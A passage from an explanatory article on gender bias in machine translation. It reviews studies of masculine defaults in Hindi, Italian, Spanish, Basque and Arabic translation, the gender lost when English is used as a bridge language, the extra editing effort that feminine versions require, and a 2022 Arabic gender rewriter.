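The second version, the Phenomenon-Aware Reranker (PAR), can keep *ne* because it allows an extra word, *mahila* ("woman") or *purush* ("man"). It first checks where the English gives the gender, which may be:

- directly, as in "She started working";
- in a later sentence, as in "The engineer completed the project. Later, she received an award";
- through a pronoun in a sentence about two people, as in "The engineer met with the nurse because he needed advice".

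PAR then gives GPT-4o-mini a prompt written for that case and picks a candidate that contains the right gendered words. The table shows how often GPT-4o-mini's translations preserved the gender.

| Method | Stated directly | Stated later | Two people | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original translation | 21.1% | 7.2% | 0.0% | 11.1% |
| SAR | 59.4% | 9.2% | 1.5% | 30.2% |
| PAR | 64.4% | 49.5% | 44.0% | 54.5% |

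For Sarvam, SAR raised the overall figure from 16.0% to 32.5% and PAR raised it to 49.7%. But the extra candidates came from GPT-4o-mini, so some of that gain comes from replacing Sarvam's translation with another model's.

A program calculated these percentages partly by looking for words like *mahila*, the same words that PAR adds. Savi and colleagues therefore asked two fluent Hindi speakers to compare 150 original translations with PAR's versions, without telling them which was which. The raters judged that PAR raised the share that preserved gender from 10.3% to 81.3% but lowered average fluency from 4.36 to 3.37 on a five-point scale. They preferred the original in 42.3% of comparisons and PAR's version in 39.3%, and called the rest ties. In a similar comparison, SAR raised the share that preserved gender by 8.3 percentage points, with almost no loss of fluency.

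How much PAR reduces fluency depends heavily on the kind of sentence. Where the English states the gender directly, preservation rose from 15% to 80% and fluency barely changed, from 4.15 to 4.06. Where the gender comes later, fluency fell from 4.57 to 2.67. In one example, PAR translated the "he" of "Later, he received an award" as *vah purush ne*, roughly "that man", which is an unnatural way to refer back to a clerk. PAR can also add an unnecessary word. The translation of "She recently became an engineer" already had the feminine verb *bani*, but PAR also added "woman" to "engineer".

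A developer could reasonably use PAR for direct statements and leave most of the others alone. Hindi speakers use *usne project poora kiya* without giving anyone's gender, so omitting it is a milder fault than calling a woman "he". In the same construction, a man and a woman both say *maine project poora kiya* for "I completed the project", so a program that corrects Hindi speech translation to match the speaker has nothing to change.

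### Losing gender through a bridge language

When Singh's systems translated into English, they necessarily dropped the speaker's gender. An English reader doesn't need it, but the loss matters if a program then translates the English into another gendered language. Developers often use English as a bridge language, or pivot, because they have few direct translations between, say, Spanish and Arabic, but plenty between each of them and English.

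Suppose a Spanish-speaking woman says that she is tired:

1. She writes *Estoy cansada*. The ending *-a* shows that the speaker is a woman.
2. The program translates this into English as "I am tired", which fits any speaker.
3. It translates the English into Arabic as أنا متعب (*ana mut'ab*), with a masculine adjective. She needed أنا متعبة (*ana mut'aba*).

Each step is an acceptable translation of the one before, but the result is wrong. A program that kept the original Spanish sentence could get the gender from *cansada* and rewrite the Arabic for a 1F speaker.

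A Google spokesperson described this method to AlgorithmWatch, a news and research organization, in 2020 and said that gender is "lost" in the bridging language. For *Female historians and male nurses do not exist*, Kayser-Bril had used Google Translate to translate 11 occupations between German, Italian, Polish, Spanish and French. Of 440 translations, 182 (41%) were wrong, mostly because a feminine form became masculine. For example, the German *die Präsidentin* (female president) became the masculine *il presidente* in Italian. Stereotypes also turned masculine forms feminine, as when the German *der Krankenpfleger* (male nurse) became *l'infirmière* (female nurse) in French. The test used isolated job titles, and Google Translate sometimes did better when nearby words were feminine.

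In a follow-up article, *Automated translation is hopelessly sexist*, Kayser-Bril found that Google made the subject of *une historienne écrit un livre* ("a female historian writes a book") masculine in other gendered languages, while Bing Translator and the European Commission's eTranslation kept it feminine.

Bridging may also explain some of the errors in the German-to-Arabic test described earlier. Kappl attributes them to the models and their training data, but did not test for bridging. In the German version of "the manager fired the cleaner because she was mad", the nouns show that "she" is the manager. In English, "she" could be either person, so a system that translated through English would have to guess.

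To measure the effect of translating through a bridge language, Cabrera and Niehues (2023), in *Gender Lost In Translation*, trained their own models on transcripts of TED talks. They used three training sets, none of which paired French with Italian. Every language pair included English in the first set, German in the second and Spanish in the third. They then translated 278 sentences in each direction between French and Italian, once through the bridge language and once directly. Direct translation between two languages that were never paired in training is called zero-shot translation. It relies on the model having learned similar internal representations for sentences with the same meaning, and Cabrera and Niehues adjusted the training to encourage this.

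The table covers words that refer to the speaker, as in "I felt alienated". Accuracy is the percentage of gendered words that matched the reference in the correct gender. A different word, such as a synonym, counts as a miss, so 19.2% does not mean that the other 80.8% were masculine. The gap is 1 minus the ratio of the lower accuracy to the higher, so 0 would mean equal accuracy.

| Bridge language in training | Route | Feminine | Masculine | Gap |
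|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Through the bridge | 19.2% | 48.7% | 0.61 |
| English | Direct | 20.2% | 48.2% | 0.58 |
| German | Through the bridge | 18.4% | 49.8% | 0.63 |
| German | Direct | 15.1% | 51.1% | 0.70 |
| Spanish | Through the bridge | 29.4% | 45.7% | 0.36 |
| Spanish | Direct | 23.8% | 50.6% | 0.53 |

When English was the bridge language, accuracy was two and a half times as high for masculine words as for feminine ones. Spanish narrowed the gap considerably, because *me sentí alienada* keeps the feminine ending that "I felt alienated" loses. A bridge language has to mark gender on the words that carry it in the source, which is probably why German didn't help despite having grammatical gender. German adjectives don't change after verbs like "to be", so a man and a woman both say *ich bin müde* for "I am tired".

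Skipping the English step helped only slightly, reducing the gap from 0.61 to 0.58. The direct model had still learned French and Italian entirely from translations to and from English, and it kept a strong masculine default. The gap was smaller, at 0.32 through English and 0.25 directly, for words about somebody other than the speaker, such as "alienated" in "my dad felt alienated", where even English usually gives the gender. The models were small and only 120 of the test sentences were about the speaker, so the exact figures may not apply to commercial systems. But even through Spanish, which could preserve the gender, feminine accuracy was 16 points below masculine.

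## How far language models still default to the masculine when they translate

Cabrera and Niehues trained their own small models, and most of the systems in the Hindi tests were conventional translation programs. Large language models learn from far more text, so one might expect them to do better. Several 2026 studies measured how often these models still choose the masculine. They also help to distinguish ignoring a gender that the sentence states from favouring one gender when the sentence states none.

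### Following a pronoun and guessing without one

*Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* (Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2026) tested three models in March on translation from English into Italian. All three have 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which is small for a language model. Llama2 is a general-purpose model from 2023. TowerBase is Llama2 after further training on text in several languages, including translations. TowerInstruct is TowerBase after instruction tuning, which here means training on examples of translation instructions and good responses.

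The sentences come from the test set of Stanovsky and colleagues, in which a pronoun gives the gender of one of two people. Manna and colleagues arranged the sentences in pairs that differ only in the pronoun:

- "The analyst consulted with the librarian because she knows a lot about books."
- "The analyst consulted with the librarian because he knows a lot about books."

The librarian should be *la bibliotecaria* in the first translation and *il bibliotecario* in the second. Minimal pair accuracy is the percentage of pairs in which both translations have the right gender. A model that always used the masculine, or always the feminine, would get half the sentences right but none of the pairs.

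For the second measure, prior bias, Manna and colleagues replaced the pronoun with "they". For example, "The developer visited the hairdresser because he needed to cut his hair" became "The developer visited the hairdresser because they needed to cut their hair". Either gender is acceptable in the Italian translation of such sentences, and prior bias is the share of masculine and feminine forms the model produces. About half the occupations are stereotypically female, so a model that only followed stereotypes would use the masculine about 50% of the time. A much higher figure points to a general preference for the masculine.

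| Model | Correct for "he" | Correct for "she" | Minimal pair accuracy | Masculine with no cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2 | 80.8% | 23.3% | 13.1% | 85.3% |
| TowerBase | 78.4% | 22.6% | 12.3% | 85.6% |
| TowerInstruct | 72.9% | 52.0% | 36.7% | 75.2% |

Llama2 and TowerBase used the masculine about 85% of the time when they had no gender cue. Even when the English had "she", they used a feminine form in less than a quarter of the sentences. They translated about one pair in eight correctly, and roughly three quarters of those pairs were about stereotypically female occupations. Neither model ever used *la meccanica*, the feminine form of "mechanic".

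TowerInstruct produced feminine forms in about 25% of the sentences without a cue, and its correct pairs were evenly split between stereotypically male and female occupations. Its accuracy for men was 8 points lower than Llama2's, so part of the improvement for women came from writing the feminine more often. That can't explain all of the improvement, because a model that ignored the pronoun and picked a gender at random would get at most 25% of the pairs right (0.5 × 0.5), and TowerInstruct got 36.7%.

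An older and smaller translation model, mBART, scored 38.5% on the same pairs in the group's earlier work. So greater size and more training text didn't by themselves make the language models better at using a pronoun.

The exact scores depend on two programs, one that finds the Italian word for the occupation and one that identifies its gender. The programs failed to find a gender in 9% to 13% of the translations. Manna and colleagues left those translations out of the prior bias figures but counted them as wrong when they calculated accuracy, which may make the models look somewhat less accurate than they are.

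### Better use of pronouns, same default

The March results suggested that instruction tuning improves the use of pronouns and weakens the masculine default. The same group's next study, *From Gender Priors to Contextual Disambiguation in MT* (Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2026), supports only the first of these effects. In November the group repeated the test with translation into Italian, Spanish, French and German. They added Gemma2, a 9-billion-parameter model from 2024, and two translation models built on it, GemmaX2 and TowerPlus.

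| Model | Pairs correct, Italian | Pairs correct, Spanish | Masculine with no cue, Italian | Masculine with no cue, Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2 | 12.9% | 16.4% | 85.8% | 85.6% |
| TowerInstruct | 33.3% | 43.6% | 76.3% | 77.7% |
| Gemma2 | 10.2% | 20.4% | 85.7% | 87.4% |
| GemmaX2 | 43.2% | 72.2% | 78.1% | 73.4% |
| TowerPlus | 64.3% | 87.0% | 89.1% | 92.8% |

TowerPlus was the best of the five at following the pronoun, but it also had the strongest masculine default. On pairs, its French and German results fall between its Italian and Spanish ones, and it chose the masculine about 90% of the time in those languages too. A developer who tested it only on sentences that state the gender could conclude that it had little bias, but a woman who asked it to translate "I am a doctor" would probably still get the masculine form.

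Manna and colleagues then looked for the parts of each model that connect the pronoun with the occupation. Language models contain hundreds of attention heads, components that carry information from earlier words to the word the model is about to write. The researchers ranked the heads by how much attention they gave to "he" or "she" while the model was writing the occupation. They then switched off the highest-ranked heads and checked whether the model's preferred article changed gender, for example from *la* to *il*. They ran this test only on pairs the model had originally translated correctly.

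In TowerPlus, switching off 7 of the 672 attention heads changed 27.2% of the feminine articles in Italian to masculine but only 0.6% of the masculine ones to feminine. In TowerInstruct, switching off 4 of 1,024 heads changed 74.3% of the feminine articles and 9.5% of the masculine ones. Switching off heads at random had almost no effect.

These results are consistent with the models writing the masculine unless a feminine cue overrides it. This would also explain how TowerPlus improved so much on pairs but kept its masculine default, since its training may have strengthened only the effect of feminine cues. The heads are probably only part of the mechanism, because the ranking misses any head that passes on the pronoun's gender indirectly.

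### Ambiguous people in ordinary sentences

Sentences about an analyst and a librarian are artificial, and most people who use a translator write about "I" and "you" more often than about mechanics. *ConGA*, from March 2026, reports a test using English sentences from recorded talks. A linguist labelled each mention of a person in the English as masculine, feminine or ambiguous, then labelled the gendered words for the same person in Italian translations by TowerInstruct and mBART.

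Of the 1,559 English labels, 909 were ambiguous. Many of these mentions have no gendered word in the Italian translation, because Italian usually omits pronouns like "I" and "you" and many of its adjectives have one form for both genders. Where the linguist could match a person of ambiguous gender to a gendered Italian word, TowerInstruct had used the masculine 215 times and the feminine 35 times (86% masculine). mBART had used the masculine 221 times and the feminine 29 times (88% masculine).

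When the English did state the gender, most of the gender errors still changed feminine to masculine. TowerInstruct made this error 8 times and never changed masculine to feminine. mBART made it 25 times and changed masculine to feminine twice.

Sometimes a model used both masculine and feminine forms for the same person. For "No, you're still dry, you're just being nice", TowerInstruct wrote the feminine *asciutta* for "dry" and the masculine *bravo* for "nice". In a sentence about women who had to leave work "once they got married, because the husbands wouldn't let them work", both models translated "married" with the feminine *sposate* but "them" with the masculine *li*.

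TowerInstruct's 86% here is higher than its 75% in the occupation test. Stereotypically female jobs may have raised the share of feminine forms in that test, while a word like "you" has no such stereotype. The linguist also counted masculine plurals as masculine, such as *convinti* in "they were completely convinced". Italian grammar accepts *convinti* for a mixed group, so some of the 215 cases are masculine generics that many Italian editors would leave unchanged. Only one linguist did the labelling, so we don't know how often a second person would have agreed.

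### Separating stereotypes from a general preference

A single percentage of masculine forms mixes the effect of stereotypes about occupations with that of a general preference for the masculine.

*Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language*, a University of the Basque Country paper also from March 2026, separated them. Basque has no grammatical gender, and even its personal pronouns are neutral. The researchers translated the sentences of Stanovsky and colleagues into Basque, which removed the "he" and "she" and left 1,827 different sentences. They then translated these into Spanish with 15 systems and into French with 14. The systems included GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Google Translate.

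Claude Sonnet 4 also extracted the occupation and its article from each translation so that the researchers could record the gender. They checked 100 sentences by hand and found the model had extracted 95.5% of the occupations correctly. They compared the results with official figures from July 2025 on how many men and women in the Basque Country do each job.

They first calculated the correlation between the two sets of percentages. It is close to 1 if jobs that employ more women are also translated as feminine more often, and close to 0 if there is no such pattern. A general preference for the masculine doesn't necessarily lower it. Suppose women make up 90%, 50% and 10% of the workers in three jobs, and a system translates the job titles as feminine 30%, 20% and 10% of the time. The correlation is 1, although 80% of the translations are masculine.

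| System | Correlation, Basque to Spanish | Correlation, Basque to French |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| NLLB-200 (3.3 billion parameters) | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| Latxa 3.1 70B | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| Google Translate | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.16 |

GPT-5 followed the real pattern of employment best in Spanish, with a correlation of 0.49, but that accounts for only about a quarter of the variation between jobs. The 70-billion-parameter model of Latxa, a version of Llama adapted to Basque, scored 0.41 in Spanish, almost twice the 0.22 of the original Llama of that size.

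The second calculation measures the general preference for the masculine, using a metric called GRAPE. For each job, GRAPE compares the share of translations that are masculine with the share of workers who are men. A score of 0 means that the two shares are equal, and a score of 1 means that the masculine share is twice the share of men in the job.

About 85% of the Spanish translations of "housekeeper" were masculine, although women make up 96.5% of housekeepers in the Basque Country. This estimate comes from the average masculine score of 23.4, which means that the share of masculine translations was 24.4 times the 3.5% share of men in the job. The same calculation gives about 98% for tailors, of whom 92.7% are women, and 93% for receptionists, of whom 89.3% are women. A system that only followed local stereotypes would have used feminine forms for most of these people. Claude Sonnet 4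 was among the three systems furthest from the official figures for housekeepers, and GPT-5 was among the three closest.

"Nurse" was the only occupation that several systems consistently made feminine more often than the statistics would predict. The researchers describe its feminine score in Spanish, 0.18, as very weak, but a feminine score can't be high when most people in a job are women. If 85% of nurses were women, a system that made every nurse a woman would score just 0.18. The very high masculine score for housekeepers also depends partly on how few of them are men. GRAPE scores are therefore a better guide to the direction of the bias than to which job has the most.

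The strong preference for the masculine did not appear when the researchers tested translation into Basque, where the systems don't have to choose a gender. They wrote a masculine and a feminine version of 363 Spanish and 155 English sentences and compared the quality of the Basque translations. With Spanish sources, every system's two scores were within half a point of each other on chrF++, a 0 to 100 measure of overlap with a reference translation. With English sources, some differences were larger, but only two were statistically significant on that measure. In both, the feminine sentences scored higher, by 1.5 points for NLLB-200 and 1.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.

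### A model that often chose the feminine in Egyptian Arabic

Italian, Spanish and French are closely related, so their results may not carry over to Arabic. Jon, Bondok and Bojar (2026), in *Current state of LLMs for Arabic dialectal machine translation*, tested a wide range of language models in November on translation between English and 16 varieties of Arabic. Most of their results are automatic scores for general quality. They also had people check 100 sentences in Egyptian Arabic from each of four models:

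- Jais-2-70B-Chat, a 70-billion-parameter model that specializes in Arabic;
- GPT-4.1-mini, a smaller commercial model from OpenAI;
- EuroLLM-9B-Instruct, a 9-billion-parameter multilingual model;
- Command-R, a 32-billion-parameter multilingual model from Cohere, in its version of August 2024.

When the English did not specify gender, Command-R often chose feminine forms, while the other three models defaulted to the masculine. In Egyptian Arabic, for instance, "I'm tired" is *ana ta'ban* for a man and *ana ta'bana* for a woman. Command-R would have been more likely than the others to write *ana ta'bana*.

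Jon and colleagues mention this in their discussion but give no count. Their error table sorts 206 errors into categories such as mistranslation and use of the wrong dialect, with no category for gender. That is reasonable, since both forms are acceptable, but nobody can calculate Command-R's share of feminine forms or compare it with TowerInstruct's 25%.

The number of relevant sentences was probably also small. In the original Arabic subtitles described earlier, 36% of sentences marked the speaker's or the listener's gender. At that rate, the Egyptian sample would contain about 36 such sentences, and the English would state the gender in some of them, so "frequently" could mean ten sentences or thirty.

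Jon and colleagues suggest Command-R's feminine default may be an implicit way of reducing bias. They don't test this, and the default could also have come by chance from the model's training texts. Whatever the cause, a feminine default is still a guess, and it would misgender a man who says he is tired.

### Newer models and tests with the gender stated

The models in these studies were mostly small, old or both by late 2026. The Italian results come from models with at most 9 billion parameters, built on language models from 2023 and 2024, and from mBART, which is older still. The Basque study is the most useful for judging large commercial models, but it tested GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, which are from 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer ones. The researchers also ran GPT-5 with its reasoning set to the minimum, so their results may not apply when the model reasons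 for longer.

Manna and colleagues give examples of ChatGPT's translations rather than a measured rate. On 26 July 2026 they had it translate two versions of "The cook prepared a soup for the housekeeper because he helped clean the room", one with "he" and one with "she". ChatGPT used the feminine *la governante* for the housekeeper in both. Its error in the "he" version follows a stereotype about housekeepers and is the opposite of defaulting to the masculine. A widely used system could therefore still ignore a pronoun in mid-2026, but one pair of sentences isn't enough to estimate how often this happens.

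*Translate With Care* (2025) reports that when the source text left gender open, Google Translate used "he" in 75% of its English translations and "she" in 19%. GPT-4, an older model, also favored "he", and chose a neutral pronoun in only 2.5% of such cases in the test set. mBART did so in 93% after the researchers trained it further on their own examples, so even an older model can learn not to guess when the target language has a neutral option.

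The closest test of a newer model translating into Arabic is by El Mekki and colleagues, whose prompts stated the genders of the speaker and listener. Native speakers found the gender correct in 95% to 100% of Gemini 3 Flash's translations, depending on the country. Command A, a later Cohere model than the one in the Egyptian check, had the same range. The lowest result for any model was 86.3%, for Aya Expanse 32B in Syrian Arabic.

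So these models can usually produce the right Arabic forms when given the gender, but the figures don't show what they would do without it. El Mekki and colleagues ran three models, Gemma 3 12B, Aya Expanse 32B and Command A, with and without the genders in the prompt, but scored the translations only with a version of BLEU. In 26 of 27 comparisons across nine dialects, adding the genders changed the score by less than one point, sometimes downwards. Either the models were already inferring some genders from the text, or the score was too coarse to reflect the corrections. Finding out would require counting the masculine and feminine forms in the translations made without the genders.

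Such a count also needs a rule for translations that have no gendered word. Manna and colleagues treated a missing gender as an error. The official accuracy score for MT-GenEval, another test of gender in translation, instead counts any output as correct unless it contains a word of the wrong gender. *Beyond "To whom it may concern"* (2026) shows that under this rule an empty output gets a perfect score, and English text copied without translation scores between 90.7% and 100% across eight languages. The study therefore counted a translation as correct only if it contained the correct gender.

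## What masculine defaults cost the people who correct them

Counts of masculine and feminine forms show how often a system defaults to the masculine, but not how much work it takes to correct. If a woman translates her biography into Italian with a machine, somebody has to find the masculine words that refer to her and change them. For *What the Harm?*, Savoldi and colleagues had 88 people correct Google Translate's output so that it referred to women or to men, and measured the effort. Studies like this are rare. Of the 133 papers in the 2025 review by Savoldi and colleagues, only 40 involved people in measuring bias, and in 27 of those, people evaluated the output.

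### The correction task

The participants were 74 professional translators and 14 Italian high-school students with good English. They worked on sets of 250 sentences, of three kinds:

- Wikipedia sentences that leave gender open, such as "Hatoyama worked as assistant professor";
- Wikipedia sentences that state it, such as "She was appointed Archdeacon of Lismore", each with a matching "he" version;
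- sentences from TED talks in which the speaker's gender is open, such as "I immediately began to doubt myself".

The professionals corrected the first kind in Italian, Spanish and German, and the other two only in Italian. The students corrected the first kind in Italian.

Each person received about 30 sentences, half to correct into the feminine and half into the masculine, and never saw the same sentence in both. They were told to make only essential corrections and to pay particular attention to the gender of words for people. None of them knew the purpose of the study beforehand.

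The editing software recorded the time spent on each sentence. Savoldi and colleagues measured the edits with HTER, the number of word changes made to the machine translation per 100 words. Suppose a program translates "The doctor and some of the patients had signed off to purchase it" into Spanish as *El doctor y algunos de los pacientes se habían apuntado para comprarlo*. The fully feminine version begins *La doctora y algunas de las pacientes*. Four of the 12 words change, so the HTER is 33.

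### Feminine versions took twice as long

The table gives the total time for 250 sentences, in hours and minutes, and the HTER.

| Participants and texts | Time, feminine | Time, masculine | HTER, feminine | HTER, masculine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals, Italian, gender stated | 2:58 | 2:11 | 8.2 | 5.2 |
| Professionals, Italian, TED talks | 2:33 | 1:27 | 8.1 | 3.2 |
| Professionals, Italian, gender open | 2:38 | 0:57 | 16.5 | 5.5 |
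| Professionals, Spanish, gender open | 2:13 | 1:13 | 14.9 | 5.8 |
| Professionals, German, gender open | 2:12 | 0:30 | 15.6 | 2.5 |
| Students, Italian, gender open | 2:08 | 0:29 | 13.2 | 1.8 |
| Average | 2:27 | 1:08 | 12.7 | 4.0 |

(The published table repeats the Italian 5.47 as the German masculine HTER, but its own average and percentage difference both imply 2.54.)

On average, the feminine versions took about twice as long as the masculine ones and needed 3.2 times as many edits. The paper's summary gives four times as many edits, which doesn't match its averages. Of the 250 Italian sentences that leave gender open, the professionals changed 243 for the feminine version and 70 for the masculine.

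The gap was smallest where the English stated the gender, but even there the professionals had to change 142 of the sentences about women and 83 of those about men.

Students and professionals did almost the same amount of extra work to produce feminine versions of the same texts. Compared with the masculine versions, these needed 11.4 more edits per 100 words from students and 11.0 more from professionals, and took each group about 100 more minutes. The percentage increase in edits was much larger for students (636%, against 202% for professionals) because they changed little except gender. The professionals also fixed other faults, such as *supervisionando*, a clumsy translation of "overseeing", and those fixes raised their masculine total. The absolute difference is therefore the better measure of the extra work the masculine default causes.

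The time gap is probably somewhat exaggerated, because Savoldi and colleagues counted unchanged sentences, most of them masculine, as taking zero seconds. A translator still has to read them. If reading and approving a sentence takes five seconds, the Italian ratio for texts that leave gender open falls from 2.8 to about 2.2.

Differences between people are unlikely to explain the result. *Machine Translation and Post-Editing* (2026) reports a gap of more than 10 HTER points between translators and language-technology experts, but in *What the Harm?* the same people corrected both the feminine and the masculine versions. Savoldi and colleagues also had volunteer and paid translators correct the same 125 sentences. The feminine versions needed 11.9 more edits per 100 words than the masculine ones when volunteers corrected them, and 12.8 more when paid translators did.

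### Who pays for the extra work

A biography might have 20 sentences of about 17 words each and leave the person's gender open. At the professionals' speed in Italian, correcting its translation would take 12.6 minutes if the person is a woman and 4.6 minutes if the person is a man. Each new text of that length about a woman would take the same eight extra minutes to correct.

If she hires a translator instead, the cost depends on how the translator charges. Savoldi and colleagues worked out two cases for an Italian text of 5,629 words. They used the professionals' average HTER, which was 10.92 for feminine versions and 4.60 for masculine ones, and assumed that a post-editor receives a percentage of a full translation rate of €0.09 per word.

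In the first case, the percentage depends on the number of edits. It is 35% for an HTER up to 10 and 40% for an HTER between 10 and 20. The masculine version costs €177.30 and the feminine version €202.63, so the client pays €25 more for the feminine. In the second case, the translator charges a flat 35%. Both versions cost €177.30, so the translator isn't paid for the extra edits the feminine version needs.

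Translators earn less per hour for the feminine version under either pricing method. At the average Italian editing times, the flat rate pays about €116 an hour for the masculine version and €65 for the feminine. The edit-based price raises the feminine figure only to about €75. Real earnings would be lower, since these times exclude reading unchanged sentences. Women made up 77% of the professionals in the study, so many of the translators who lose this income would be women.

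The evidence for the client's extra €25 is weaker than the evidence for the extra time, because the €25 depends on the feminine average being just above the threshold of 10. The feminine averages for the TED sentences and for the sentences that state gender were both below 10, so a client who bought only one of those sets would have paid the same for the feminine and masculine versions.

### Representation and quality of service

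Researchers on bias distinguish representational harm, which affects how a group appears, from allocative harm, in which a group gets less of something useful. If translated articles turn most women doctors into men, readers see fewer women doctors, whether or not any of those women ever used the program. This is representational harm. Unequal quality of service, in which a product works less well for some of its users, is a form of allocative harm. The 2021 survey by Savoldi and colleagues connects the two: if translation is a resource, a program that under-represents women also gives them less of it.

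*What the Harm?* measures quality of service, so its results don't show what readers come to believe about women. The extra work of correcting the output also falls on anyone else who wants feminine forms, including a man who writes feminine generics to avoid the masculine default.

In a paper for the *4th Workshop on Gender-Inclusive Translation Technologies*, Daems, Van Hee and Van Muylem (2026) looked instead at representation in Dutch subtitles. They showed 77 people a 90-second clip in which a mother talks about her non-binary child. A machine translation system had turned the singular "they" into a Dutch plural, as if the mother were talking about several people. Viewers found the plural less suitable than either of the two pronouns that human translators had used. Measuring editing effort would not have captured this harm, because the viewers didn't have to correct anything.

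### Automatic scores are a poor guide to effort

Savoldi and colleagues also checked whether automatic scores reflect the effort of correcting translations. They scored Google's output against feminine and masculine references, much as in the Arabic test, and compared the BLEU difference for each sentence with the difference in effort. The correlation should be negative, because a higher BLEU score should mean less work, but it was only −0.19 for edits and −0.18 for time. COMET's correlations were no stronger, at −0.12 and −0.17. Edits and time correlated with each other at 0.54.

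The design of the study may have weakened these correlations. Because nobody corrected the same sentence twice, two different people produced its feminine and masculine versions, and the difference between them includes their personal habits. The scores for whole sets of texts agree better with the effort:

| Texts corrected by professionals | BLEU gap | HTER gap |
|---|---|---|
| Italian, gender stated | 2.0 | 3.0 |
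| Italian, TED talks | 6.4 | 4.9 |
| Italian, gender open | 9.2 | 11.0 |
| Spanish, gender open | 11.0 | 9.1 |
| German, gender open | 10.2 | 13.1 |

A developer could therefore use BLEU to find the kinds of text that need the most correction, but not to estimate how much extra time the correction takes. Spanish has the largest BLEU gap in the table, but its feminine versions took 60 extra minutes, compared with 102 for German.

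### Arabic and more ordinary texts

The study did not include Arabic, although MT-GenEval, the source of its Wikipedia sentences, also covers Arabic and Hindi. In the Arabic subtitles described earlier, roughly 16% to 19% of the words are gendered in lines that mark only the speaker's or the listener's gender, compared with 14% in the Italian sentences that leave gender open. Correcting such a line might therefore take about as many edits per 100 words in Arabic as in Italian, but nearly two thirds of the subtitle lines contain nothing to correct.

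That difference matters for other languages too, because every sentence in the study refers to a person whose gender the translation must mark. Savoldi and colleagues chose such sentences to resemble biographies, CVs and administrative texts. For the TED set, they kept only sentences in which Google's translation contained at least one of the gendered words in the reference. A user who translates a recipe or a manual would have far less to fix.

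The instructions probably also increased the number of edits. Participants had to use the target gender for every person whose gender was left open, so in the Spanish example above they would have changed the patients along with the doctor. A woman doctor correcting a text about herself could leave *algunos de los pacientes* as a masculine generic and make two edits instead of four.

Time and edits don't capture all the effort either. In *Faster, but not less demanding* (2025), 12 language professionals translated English texts about non-binary people into German or post-edited machine translations of them. Post-editing was usually faster than translating from scratch, but the participants generally still found the work mentally demanding. Savoldi and colleagues left non-binary forms out of their study because some participants would have known them better than others, which would have made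 the times harder to interpret.

Nobody appears to have repeated the study, either with Arabic or with a newer system. The closest later work is *OUVIA* (Attanasio, Savoldi and colleagues, 2026), which tested speech translation from English into Portuguese. In it, 174 men and women recorded requests, such as a question for a pharmacist, and rated how usable the translations were on a five-point scale. Women did not consistently give lower ratings than men. Among native speakers of Hindi, women's ratings were about 0.2 points lower, which is weak evidence of a difference. White American women rated the translations slightly higher than white American men did. *OUVIA* did not separate gendered wording from other errors, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the earlier result.

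### People who cannot correct the output

Every participant in *What the Harm?* could read both languages. Many people use a translation program because they can't, and they may never notice that it has misgendered them. The study measured editing effort, and an error left in the text takes none, so the figures leave these users out. Savoldi and colleagues expect the harm to be greater for these users.

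Research on other kinds of error supports this. In *Toward Machine Translation Literacy* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), 452 visitors to a language museum in Washington used English translations of Spanish messages to decide which of two pictures matched the message. Visitors highly proficient in Spanish could detect every type of error, but the 63 who knew no Spanish detected none, even when the English was odd, as in "a bristle instrument" for a stringed one.

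A wrong gender is even harder to spot, because the sentence usually reads well. *Sono stanco* ("I am tired", said by a man) is correct Italian, and a reader who doesn't know the writer has no reason to suspect that she is a woman. The writer won't see the mistake either if she can't read Italian.

She may also trust the translation too much. Because the speakers in the Portuguese study might not be able to read the output, Attanasio and colleagues asked them for ratings both before and after they learned how well a Portuguese reader had understood the message. The average rating fell by 0.2 to 0.4 points in all three language groups. For a speaker who can't read the output, automatic post-editing would save time and also remove the need to find the errors herself, since she would only have to state her gender.

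## The 2022 Arabic rewriter, which edits one word at a time

The Arabic gender rewriter that Alhafni and colleagues built in 2022 works in three steps. A classifier labels the gender of each word, the program looks for replacements for words that conflict with the target gender, and a language model chooses among the resulting sentences.

A good example comes from Alhafni, Habash and colleagues (2022), in *The Shared Task on Gender Rewriting*, which reports on a competition the group organized. A woman says to a group of women سعيدة حقا بمعرفتكن يا سيدات, "Really glad to know you, ladies". If a man says it to a group of men, three of the five words have to change:

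| Original word | Meaning | Label | Version for a man speaking to men |
|---|---|---|---|
| *sa'ida* | glad | 1F+B | *sa'id* |
| *haqqan* | really | B | *haqqan* |
| *bi-ma'rifatikunna* | to know you | B+2F | *bi-ma'rifatikum* |
| *ya* | a particle used when addressing somebody | B | *ya* |
| *sayyidat* | ladies | 2F+B | *sada* (gentlemen) |

### Labelling each word

The first half of a label describes the base of the word, and the second half describes its enclitic. The base of *bi-ma'rifatikunna* is *ma'rifa*, "knowledge", a feminine noun. The base is still labeled B, because its gender doesn't depend on the speaker or the listener. The enclitic *-kunna* ("you", for several women) is labeled 2F.

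Each half can be 1M, 1F, 2M, 2F or B, so there are 25 possible labels. Only 21 occur in the Arabic Parallel Gender Corpus, and eight of those occur just once. Labels with a 1M or 1F enclitic are rare because "my" and "me" have no gender in Arabic. The few that occur presumably come from sentences like "I'm a man who knows his job", where the ending for "his" refers to the speaker.

Alhafni and colleagues built the classifier from CAMeLBERT, a language model trained on a large amount of Modern Standard Arabic, the variety used in news and official writing. They trained it further on the labelled words of the corpus. CAMeLBERT splits some words into pieces, and the classifier predicts each word's label from its first piece. Arabic usually marks gender at the end of a word, but the model's representation of the first piece also reflects the rest of the word and the sentence.

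The classifier needs that context because the written word *tarhal* can mean "you leave", said to a man, or "she leaves". If the listener is a woman, the program should change *tarhal* to *tarhali* only when it means "you leave".

On the development set, which the researchers used to compare versions of the program, the classifier labelled 98.9% of words correctly. But a program that labelled every word B would score 90.6%, because only 4,628 of the set's 49,257 words are gendered. The classifier got about 540 words wrong. If all of those were gendered words, it mislabelled about 12% of the gendered words in the set.

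The program then compares the labels with the target. For a 1M/2M target, "glad", "to know you" and "ladies" all conflict. For a 1F/2M target only the last two do, and for 1F/2F the sentence stays as it is.

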